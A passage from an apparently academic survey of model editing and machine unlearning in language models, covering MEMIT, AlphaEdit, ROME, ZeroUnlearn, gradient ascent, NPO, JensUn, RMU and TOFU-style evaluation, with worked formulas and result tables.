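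MEMIT also divides the work between layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, the range where tracing suggested that MLP layers recall facts. It first finds the residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would produce each new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target, and reruns the model because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remaining difference, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If each edit adds its intended share, all six layers contribute equally and none has to change much.

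Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J with facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. After MEMIT made all the edits together, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of reworded versions. After ROME made them in sequence, it correctly answered 21.0% and 19.6%. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME.

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by restricting edits to the null space of the stored keys, the set of directions that none of those keys uses. They build a matrix $P$ that keeps only these directions and apply the change $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$. For the stored keys $K_0$,

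$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so their values stay exactly as they were. The equation holds only if unused directions exist. Fang and colleagues estimate the stored keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, and since real data rarely leaves a direction completely unused, they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^T$ is at most 0.01.

The two-neuron layer has no unused direction, since its eigenvalues are 4 and 1. With a cut-off of 2, however, the null-space method would treat the rare direction, whose eigenvalue is 1, as unused. The table compares the results, with both of MEMIT's weighting constants set to 1 and without the extra term that AlphaEdit uses to keep its changes small.

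| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT formula | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the target | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.44) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, −0.20) | (1, −0.11) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 0.20) | (0, 0.56) | (0, 0) |

The null-space edit protects the common key perfectly and wipes out the rare one. Something similar may happen in real models. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9% of CounterFact prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which was better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well short of the protection the equation implies. The keys of similar subjects may lie partly in directions that were rare in the Wikipedia sample, or the edits may affect them through later layers.

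### Edits that arrive one after another

Corrections and deletion requests rarely arrive in one batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a test in which MEMIT made 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one at a time. The score for facts about similar subjects declined continuously. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME did, and it was less likely to make a single edit that disabled the whole model.

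Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, attributed much of this damage to growth in the edited weights. They extended the test to 10,000 edits, made one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 edits, and the model could also no longer classify the sentiment of a sentence. Batch editing still worked at 10,000, so the number of facts alone could not have caused the breakdown.

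Liu and colleagues proved upper bounds on the size of the weight matrix after $t$ edits, assuming that the keys and gaps stay bounded. The bound grows in proportion to $t$ if a method doesn't account for its earlier edits, as with MEMIT. It grows only as $\log t$ if the method adds the earlier keys to the protected ones, as AlphaEdit does. The bound is constant for batch editing. These are worst cases, and the assumption fails near a collapse because the keys and gaps grow along with the weights. The measured weights nevertheless grew in the same order as the bounds.

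Their remedy is a sequential update that reaches the same weights as a batch containing every edit so far. With the weighting constants set to 1, their formula rearranges to

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_j k_{j+1})\, k_{j+1}^T A_{j+1}^{-1}, \qquad A_{j+1} = A_j + k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$$

Each edited key updates the matrix $A$, which starts as $C$ and stays the same size however many edits are made. To keep the equivalence exact, the operator must also compute every key and target value from the original model, because the edited model drifts. The guarantee covers edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent targets, but not MEMIT's usual procedure, in which each layer's change alters the next layer's keys. Liu and colleagues found that the method still performed well with that procedure.

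On Qwen3-8B, this version of MEMIT succeeded on 98.8% of CounterFact edits after the first 1,000 and 91.3% after 10,000. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Stable weights evidently prevent collapse, but they don't make each edit precise. The success rate on reworded prompts was 54.4% after 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000, and the score for leaving other answers unchanged fell from 11.3% to 8.8%.

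The method is awkward for unlearning because the operator has to keep the original weights. When the goal is to correct facts, this only takes some extra storage. But an operator who answers deletion requests would have to keep a model that still contains everything people had asked to have deleted.

### Implied facts and realistic questions

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that makes single edits and then tests the model on related facts. Prominent editing methods often failed to change these related facts consistently. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, so it could well miss other inconsistencies.

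Meng and colleagues note that ROME needs a second edit to change the same fact in reverse. But an edit can also have unintended effects on free text. After they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim fits the new profession, but it is false and was not part of the edit.

Missing ripple effects, where an edit fails to update related facts, are an inconvenience when someone corrects a fact. In unlearning, they bring back the problem of deep unlearning, because the related facts can reveal the one that was meant to be removed. For example, if a model places the Space Needle in Paris but still lists it among the sights of Washington State, a user can infer roughly where it really is.

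Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers test the edited model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets. They took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, inserted the right answers with six editing methods, making one edit per copy of the model, and asked the questions again in the normal way. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. ROME scored 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, and GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate store, 1.2%.

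They traced the gap mainly to two practices in earlier tests. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer before each new token, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer, so an edited model gets full credit even if it names the right person and then rambles. For example, after one edit, a model gave the target answer, Mary Kom, to a question about India's upper house, then added a remark about Olympic boxing.

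Yang and colleagues measured these effects separately on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. With ordinary task instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. In a comparison that used stricter grading, letting the answer run to its natural end lowered the score from 78.3% to 55.6%. At least for ROME, cutting the answer short hid more failures than teacher forcing did. Cutting answers short would be particularly risky in an unlearning test, because a model could refuse in its first sentence and give the old answer in its second.

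They also applied 1,000 edits in sequence. Each of three models then answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly with ROME, and at most 0.2% with MEMIT. Applying the edits in larger batches improved MEMIT's results, but no method they tried in batches reached 30% at 1,000 edits. Meng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report much higher scores for batch edits, but they used other datasets and more lenient scoring, so their results do not show how accurately the edited models would answer in free text.

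### A refusal as the new answer

Editing becomes a form of unlearning if the new answer is a refusal. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has truly forgotten something should respond as it would to a question about unfamiliar material, and that instruction-tuned models usually say they don't know the answer to such questions. A retrained reference model might sometimes guess instead. Still, a refusal is more useful than gibberish, and it provides the target output that editing methods need.

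Li and colleagues tested methods for making Llama 2 7B forget 40 facts from its pretraining, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They scored the model's answers by word overlap with the correct ones. The original model scored 0.82. A good method should lower the values in the first two columns of the table while keeping those in the third high. WISE is an editing method that stores changes in added weights. Gradient difference is a fine-tuning method that raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set.

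| Method | Target facts | Reworded questions | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

AlphaEdit did better than gradient difference on all three measures. ROME and MEMIT badly damaged the model, as their scores on retained facts show. Li and colleagues avoided this by using one refusal for many questions. They joined five questions into each prompt, so they needed only 16 edits for 80 facts. To score each method, they subtracted its overlap on targets from 1 and added its overlap on retained facts, so a perfect method would score 2. With the joined prompts, ROME and MEMIT scored 1.62 and 1.63, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64 and slightly above gradient difference at 1.60.

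The advantage did not extend to everything a model learns. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on invented contracts until it recalled them perfectly, then tried to remove 20 details. AlphaEdit lowered the overlap on those details to 0.05, but it also lowered the overlap on the retained details to 0.25. Gradient difference kept an overlap of 0.80 on the retained details but left 0.25 on the targeted ones.

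The wording of the refusal also matters. When the target was a stock phrase such as "I don't know", the model edited with AlphaEdit answered the question about *Pride and Prejudice* with "204 years ago". Li and colleagues therefore had the model write a tailored refusal for each question before the edit. With this change, twenty human raters found the refusals after AlphaEdit more trustworthy and more relevant to the question.

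These scores only measure the output, and the way the methods work gives reason to doubt that the old association has gone. WISE leaves the pretrained weights unchanged by design, so it succeeds here by suppressing the old association. ROME overwrites what one layer returns for the target key, but it finds the new value $v_*$ by searching for a vector that makes the whole model give the new answer. If other layers still make the old answer more likely, the search finds a vector strong enough to outweigh their contribution without removing it.

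A ROME edit is also easy to undo for anyone who knows the two vectors behind it, because subtracting their outer product restores the original matrix exactly. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one structure can help identify the edited layer, and how the edited matrix can help identify the kind of fact that changed. An outsider would still have to recover the vectors, which is harder.

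An edit can add a new answer without disturbing the old weights. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added associations to a small GPT-2-style model by rewriting one spare neuron. The desired token rose from 578th place to first, while the loss on other text increased by 0.25%. A rank-one update increased that loss about forty times as much just to bring the token into the top ten. Oskin's associations were new to the model, so there was no old answer to override. The result is encouraging for adding knowledge, but it also illustrates that a changed answer can be poor evidence of what else the weights hold.

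### ZeroUnlearn

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, address this weakness by acting on the old value as well as the new one. As in editing, they map each target key to a neutral value, such as one that makes the model end its reply. They also require the layer's new output to be at right angles to its old output for the target facts. For a small number of facts, they replace $W$ with $DW$, where

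$$D = P\tilde{D}, \qquad P = I - VV^T$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the old outputs, so $P$ removes every component in those directions. A closed-form solution then gives the $\tilde{D}$ that best maps the targets to the neutral value while preserving a sample of other facts.

AlphaEdit's projection acts on keys to protect the facts to be kept, whereas this one acts on outputs to block the answer to be removed, for every key. In the two-neuron layer, $P$ reduces the target's old output, (1, 1), to zero. But it also changes the common key's output from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), because it removes the component along (1, 1), which is (0.5, 0.5). No choice of $\tilde{D}$ can restore that component. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and loses at most one for each target fact, so the average damage should be far smaller. The damage may be worst for facts that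 share the old answer, such as those about other landmarks in Seattle.

Lin and colleagues removed 50 facts at a time and repeated the test with ten random selections. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the old CounterFact answer fell to 0%, while ROME left it at 24.4%. For 1,000 facts they used a different version, which adds a change to $W$, protects other keys much as AlphaEdit does, and only penalises overlap with the old outputs. On Llama 3.2 3B, this version reduced the probability of the old CounterFact answers from 22.1% to 0%, and from 19.6% to 5.1% on reworded questions, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. It was much less effective on zsRE, where the probability of the old answer fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%.

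As evidence of removal, Lin and colleagues plotted one MLP layer's outputs for the target facts, compressed to two dimensions. After ZeroUnlearn, the outputs formed a separate cluster from the originals. After AlphaEdit and MEMIT, they largely overlapped with the originals, which fits the suspicion that those methods can change an answer without changing much of the computation behind it. However, a two-dimensional plot hides most differences. ZeroUnlearn's objective also directly pushes the outputs away from the originals, so their separation confirms that the optimisation worked but provides little evidence about the rest of the network.

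The projection used for small sets of facts supports a stronger claim than a refusal does, because an MLP layer with the new matrix cannot write the old vectors into the residual stream for any prompt. The edit does not restrict the attention layers or the unedited MLP layers, any of which may still carry the fact.

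## Fine-tuning a model to forget

Model editing computes a change to selected weights. Fine-tuning starts from a loss and leaves gradient descent to find the change, which may affect every weight in the model. The loss usually has two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss depends on how the model behaves on the forget set, and the retain loss on how it behaves on the retain set. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss.

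Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Some lower the probability of the old answer without specifying what the model should say instead. Others train the model to give a different answer, usually a refusal. A third group scrambles the activations that the target knowledge produces. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead sort methods by intention. They class gradient ascent and methods derived from it as attempts to remove knowledge, and refusal training and scrambled activations as attempts to suppress it. But they report growing evidence that gradient ascent only suppresses knowledge in practice, so a method's intention does not reliably predict its effect.

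### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues brought to language models, reverses the usual training step, so each step makes the text to be forgotten less probable. If $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, the method minimises the average of its logarithm over the forget set:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

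Gradient ascent is meant to undo the original training steps by reversing them, although later training has built on those steps. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that it puts the model on a new path and leaves most of its internal representations intact.

The loss also has no minimum. The logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6 and that of $10^{-10}$ is −23, so the loss can keep falling long after the answer has become too improbable to appear. Gradient ascent pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely. A language model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient on these scores has a total size of $2(1-p)$. This is 0.15 when the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, as in the causal tracing example, and 2.00, or thirteen times as large, when the probability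 has fallen to 0.001.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result of gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. They also tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. When they used it to make Llama 2 7B forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after six steps and then deteriorated sharply. An operator could stop at the right step, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern for predicting it.

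GradDiff, or gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Each GradDiff step makes the forget set's answers less probable and the retain set's answers more probable. This slows the damage, but the forget term still has no minimum. In the same TOFU test, GradDiff also peaked at the sixth step and then declined.

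The two terms can also pull the same weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a variant that scales both gradients to the same length before combining them, so that neither overwhelms the other. Another option is a retain loss that penalises any difference between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model, instead of training on the correct answers. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that such methods damaged other knowledge less than methods that train on the retained answers.

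### Making the push fade

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push as the answer disappears. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, both relative to the original model. NPO has no preferred answer and treats every answer in the forget set as the rejected one. If $r$ is the new probability of the answer divided by the old, the loss is

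$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by an adaptive weight for each example:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls as follows.

| New probability divided by old ($r$) | $r^{0.1}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
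| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 | 0.02 |

At the start, $r$ is 1 and a training step is the same as in gradient ascent. By the time the answer is ten billion times less probable, the weight on the gradient has fallen below 0.2. A long answer can reach such a ratio through moderate changes to each token, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Cutting each token in a twenty-token answer to a third of its former probability gives $r \approx 3 \times 10^{-10}$. But if the one-token answer "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001, the weight is still about 0.67, so NPO with this $\beta$ behaves much like gradient ascent on very short answers. A smaller $\beta$ brings the two methods closer, and their gradients become the same as $\beta$ approaches zero.

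Zhang and colleagues proved that, for their simple classifier, NPO's distance from the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice they combine NPO with the same retain loss as GradDiff. They expected this to protect the model's other abilities, but on TOFU it also improved forgetting, at least until the retain loss had twice the weight of the NPO loss. They attribute this to the retain loss preserving the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then writes a normal sentence with the wrong details, which is roughly what a model that had never read about the author would do.

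Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found two faults in NPO, both caused by the comparison with the original model. First, every example starts with a weight of 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent and can do much of its damage early. Second, the weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, regardless of its current value. Suppose two answers now have a probability of 0.001, but one started at 0.9 and the other at 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, their weights are 0.67 and 0.89. The answer that the model had memorised more strongly gets the smaller weight, although it is probably harder to remove.

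Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model from the forget loss. In place of $r$ it uses the typical probability of a token in the answer, $q = \pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With an optional margin set to zero, as Fan and colleagues usually have it, the loss and weight are

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + q^{\beta}\right)\right] \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{|y|} \cdot \frac{2q^{\beta}}{1 + q^{\beta}}$$

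Each training step now most strongly suppresses answers to which the model still assigns high probability. Dividing by the length turns a sum over tokens into an average, so long answers no longer dominate. NPO and SimNPO remain standard points of comparison. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests SimNPO, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its own method with NPO.

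None of these losses controls where the lost probability goes. A model that no longer answers "Seattle" might answer "the largest city in Washington State", which reveals the same information. Ren and colleagues describe the inverted hinge loss, which is designed to raise the probability of the most likely alternative to the correct token. This keeps the text fluent, but the alternative may be another form of the same answer.

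PERMU, introduced by Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tries to suppress all forms of an answer together. It perturbs the forget examples to imitate the prompts an attacker might use, and trains the model to reduce the probability of every token connected with the answer. *Erasing Without Remembering* reports that after unlearning with 15 earlier methods, models still recalled reworded answers and held the facts in their intermediate layers. An earlier version of the paper therefore also measured how the answer's first token ranked across the layers, and found that it ranked lower after PERMU than after the other methods. This is better evidence of forgetting than a changed output, though a low rank for one token does not show that the layers have lost the fact.

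### Training a different answer

In an early and much-cited experiment, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 7B. They decided against gradient ascent because most words in a novel are ordinary language unrelated to the plot. If the text reads "My name is Harry", gradient ascent mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". And if a sentence asks for Harry's best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

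Instead, they estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point. They had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and ran the original model on the translated text. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens whose scores rose in this reinforced copy were probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered the scores of those tokens:

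$$g = b - \alpha \max(0,\; s - b)$$

Here $b$ is the original model's score for a token, $s$ is the reinforced copy's score and $g$ is the resulting generic score. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose the original scores are 10 for "Ron", 9 for "Hermione" and 6 for "them", and the reinforced copy's scores are 11, 10.5 and 6. The generic scores are then 5, 1.5 and 6, so "them" becomes the target. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to predict these generic tokens when it read the original text.

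The fine-tuning took about half an hour on four graphics processors. When asked who Harry Potter was, the new model described a British actor, writer and director. But it still retained the word "Mudblood". *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon argued that removing Harry Potter was harder than reported, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) recovered facts about the characters by asking the model questions in Russian.

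Most later methods of this type use a refusal as the new answer, so they need no dictionary. The simplest version replaces each answer in the forget set with "I don't know" and trains the model in the normal way. Another version uses DPO, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer as the rejected one.

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) argues that ordinary refusal training does most of its harm in the first steps. Before training, the model gives the refusal's tokens a very low probability $q$, so the push towards each token, $2(1-q)$, is close to its maximum. A retain loss that compares the model with its original version has no effect yet, because the model has not changed. The weights therefore make a large initial move that the retain loss does not restrain.

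Their method, JensUn, replaces the usual loss with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M)$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(P/M)$ when outcomes follow $P$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed $\log 2$. The forget loss is its sum over the tokens of the refusal, between the model's output and a distribution that puts all the probability on the required token. The push towards that token is

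$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

| Probability of the refusal token | Push with the usual loss | Push with JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The gradient of JensUn's forget loss is small at first, largest when the refusal is already fairly probable, and then small again. The retain loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the new and original models' outputs on the retain set. Each training step therefore moves the model a little towards the refusal and corrects any drift elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that the two gradients were similar in size during training, whereas with the KL loss the forget gradient was much larger early on. The quality of the KL-trained model's other answers fell at this stage and did not recover. However, JensUn's small initial gradient may make training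 slow to start if the model gives the refusal an extremely low probability.

JensUn trains a model to replace the old answer with "No idea", repeated and cut to the same length. Peleg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on JensUn, found that models often began this refusal and then continued with something else. One answer began with "No" and became a remark about the lead singer of the band No Doubt. Cutting the refusal may be part of the cause, because when the old answer is one token long, the target is only "No" and the model does not learn how to finish.

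Their successor, JensUn++, makes several changes:

- The refusal is a full sentence based on how the original model responds to questions about things that do not exist. For Llama it is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."
- Half of the loss for each answer falls on its first token, since a wrong first token sends the rest of the answer in another direction.
- Training sometimes places the beginning of the old answer before the refusal. If the old answer is "73 seconds after liftoff", the model may see "73 seconds" and must then switch to "Unfortunately". It must also prefer "Unfortunately" at each earlier position.
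- The forget loss is multiplied by the size of the retain gradient divided by the size of the forget gradient, as long as neither loss is close to zero. This keeps the two in balance throughout training.
- Each batch pairs questions of the same form from the two sets, so that the model cannot learn to refuse a form of question.

Switching from a partial answer to a refusal matters because an attacker can write the first words of a reply and let the model continue. A model trained to refuse only at the beginning of a reply might then complete the old answer.

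### Scrambling the activations

Hazardous knowledge is hard to write down as a list of questions and answers, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) changes how a model represents hazardous texts, such as research papers on dangerous pathogens. The first version of this method gave the model two prompts, one that called it a novice in a field and one that called it an expert. Training then pushed the model's activations for hazardous texts in the direction from the expert activations to the novice ones.

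The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* replaced this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which uses a random direction. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ those of the original model. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

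Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ sets the length of the target. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* explains, the vector stays the same throughout training, so the activations for all hazardous texts move towards a single point. Each training step changes the weights of a few consecutive layers to move the forget set's activations towards that point while keeping the retain set's activations where they were. When the model is asked a hazardous question, the later layers then receive an input that has little to do with the question.

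RMU doesn't diverge as gradient ascent does, because its push on the activations is proportional to their remaining distance from the target and disappears when they reach it, though they may never do so. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024) reports that the forget loss fails to converge when the activations are longer than $c$. Activations grow longer in deeper layers, so RMU works less well there. Adaptive RMU solves this by replacing $c$ with $\beta\|h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|$, a multiple of the original activations' length.

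Other variants of RMU change the direction in which it pushes activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) includes one that adds a random vector to the original activations, so the target differs from text to text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features alike, including those shared with harmless knowledge, and its method steers only selected features. Ren and colleagues describe a method that combines scrambling with refusal training by moving the activations into a region where the model normally refuses. RMU and its adaptive version were still the main baselines in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

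Peleg and colleagues used RMU to remove facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a model. When only the forget set mentioned "Challenger", every capitalised "Challenger" triggered the scrambling, while "challenger" had no effect. When they asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the model repeated the word "Answer". It had apparently learned to react to the name, which it could do without any change to its stored knowledge of the accident.

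### Gibberish, false statements and refusals

How a model answers questions about the target depends largely on the response its forget loss specifies. Gradient ascent specifies no replacement answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that it tends to produce repeated words or meaningless sentences. Training on "I don't know" and DPO produced readable refusals, but the models also refused common-sense questions. NPO with a retain loss produced fluent answers with false details, although Fan and colleagues found that it sometimes produced repetitive text.

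Peleg and colleagues removed four topics from models, one after another, then counted gibberish in the models' replies. The topics were the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

| Method | Gibberish, Llama 3.2 3B | Gibberish, Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| GradDiff | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| JensUn | 77.2% | 73.2% |
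| NPO | 25.3% | 12.8% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 0.0% |

JensUn's high figures show that training a model to refuse does not guarantee that it will. NPO's lower figures are only partly reassuring, because a fluent reply may be false. When Peleg and colleagues asked about a well-known incident in Spears's life, the NPO and GradDiff models replied with lurid sexual claims. Peleg and colleagues consider such output ethically and legally unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree when the target is a living person. Someone who asks a company to delete an embarrassing fact would not want the model to replace it with an invented scandal.

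A false answer about an invented author or a fictional wizard does less harm, but it can still mislead. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that Eldan and Russinovich's model, when asked who wrote the Harry Potter series, replied that no such series existed. A model never trained on the books would have no reason to say this, so the fine-tuning had replaced true information with a false claim.

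Training a model to refuse avoids this problem, but the model can also start refusing other questions. Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 replies from a JensUn model to related questions it should still have answered, and found that 4.2% were refusals or broken text.

### Whether a refusal counts as forgetting

Whether a model must lose knowledge or only stop expressing it depends on the purpose of the removal. If a developer wants to keep a model from explaining how to make a pathogen, a dependable refusal is enough. Ren and colleagues accept suppression for such filtering, but point out that data protection law may require actual removal. A developer who needs removal cannot tell from a refusal whether the model still has the knowledge.

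Zhang and colleagues consider refusals tolerable for blocking unwanted content but unsatisfactory for imitating retraining, because a retrained reference model may guess instead of refusing. Ren and colleagues note that a refusal may also reveal that knowledge has been removed, whereas a plausible wrong answer hides the removal. JensUn++ partly avoids this objection by using the model's own response to questions about things that do not exist, which is close to how that model responds when it does not know something.

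A model fine-tuned to forget a topic may be quite different internally from one that never learned it. To refuse questions about the Challenger disaster and still answer questions about the shuttle's earlier flights, a model has to tell them apart. It must therefore keep some representation of the topic, even if it has lost the facts. A model that had never encountered the disaster would not make this distinction.

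A system can also produce the same refusals without any unlearning. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), a filter in front of a TOFU model returned a fixed response to questions about the target and otherwise let the correct answer through. The paper also counted a Llama 2 reply denying knowledge of a time-travel device from the Harry Potter books as correct unlearning.

Developers often save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, a technique known as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ren and colleagues point out that unlearning this way leaves the old knowledge in the original weights, as WISE does, whichever forget loss developers use. Removing the added weights restores the original model, so developers can tell that the knowledge remains without testing the model's answers.

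## Measuring what was forgotten and what was kept

Selective unlearning can fail through under-forgetting, where questions in another form still elicit the target knowledge, or over-forgetting, where knowledge outside the target is damaged. A test that measures only one of these failures can rank a useless method first, such as one that leaves the model unchanged if the test covers only over-forgetting, or one that wrecks the model if it covers only under-forgetting.

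Over-forgetting is the harder failure to measure. Peleg and colleagues note that the forget set is a finite list of facts, although people can ask about each one in countless ways. The model should retain everything else it knows, and since nobody has a list of that, testers have to sample it.

Suppose a tester picks 400 random questions that the original model could answer, and the unlearned model still answers all of them. The tester can then be 95% confident that the method damaged less than about 0.75% of the sampled pool of facts. If that pool contains ten million facts, up to 75,000 of them could still be damaged. The damage will probably be concentrated among facts closely related to the target, and a random sample contains few questions about those. The choice of questions used to test retained knowledge therefore matters more than their number.

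### Invented authors and a statistical test

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made the problem more manageable in *TOFU* by inventing the target knowledge. They had GPT-4 write questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, fine-tuned models on the full set, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 authors. In an early version, most of the fictional authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "whispers" or "echoes" in the title. A model could guess such details without having learned them, so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other attributes in advance.

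Their main measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio, which compares how probable the model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i|q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(\tilde{a}|q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, the $w_i$ are five wrong answers in the same form, and the exponents correct for length. If the right answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a wrong one might be that she writes romance. If the tokens of the right answer have a typical probability of 0.8 and those of the wrong answers 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. The ratio can stay low even when the model no longer gives the right answer, as long as the model still assigns that answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Maini and colleagues reword the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact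 sentence in the training data.

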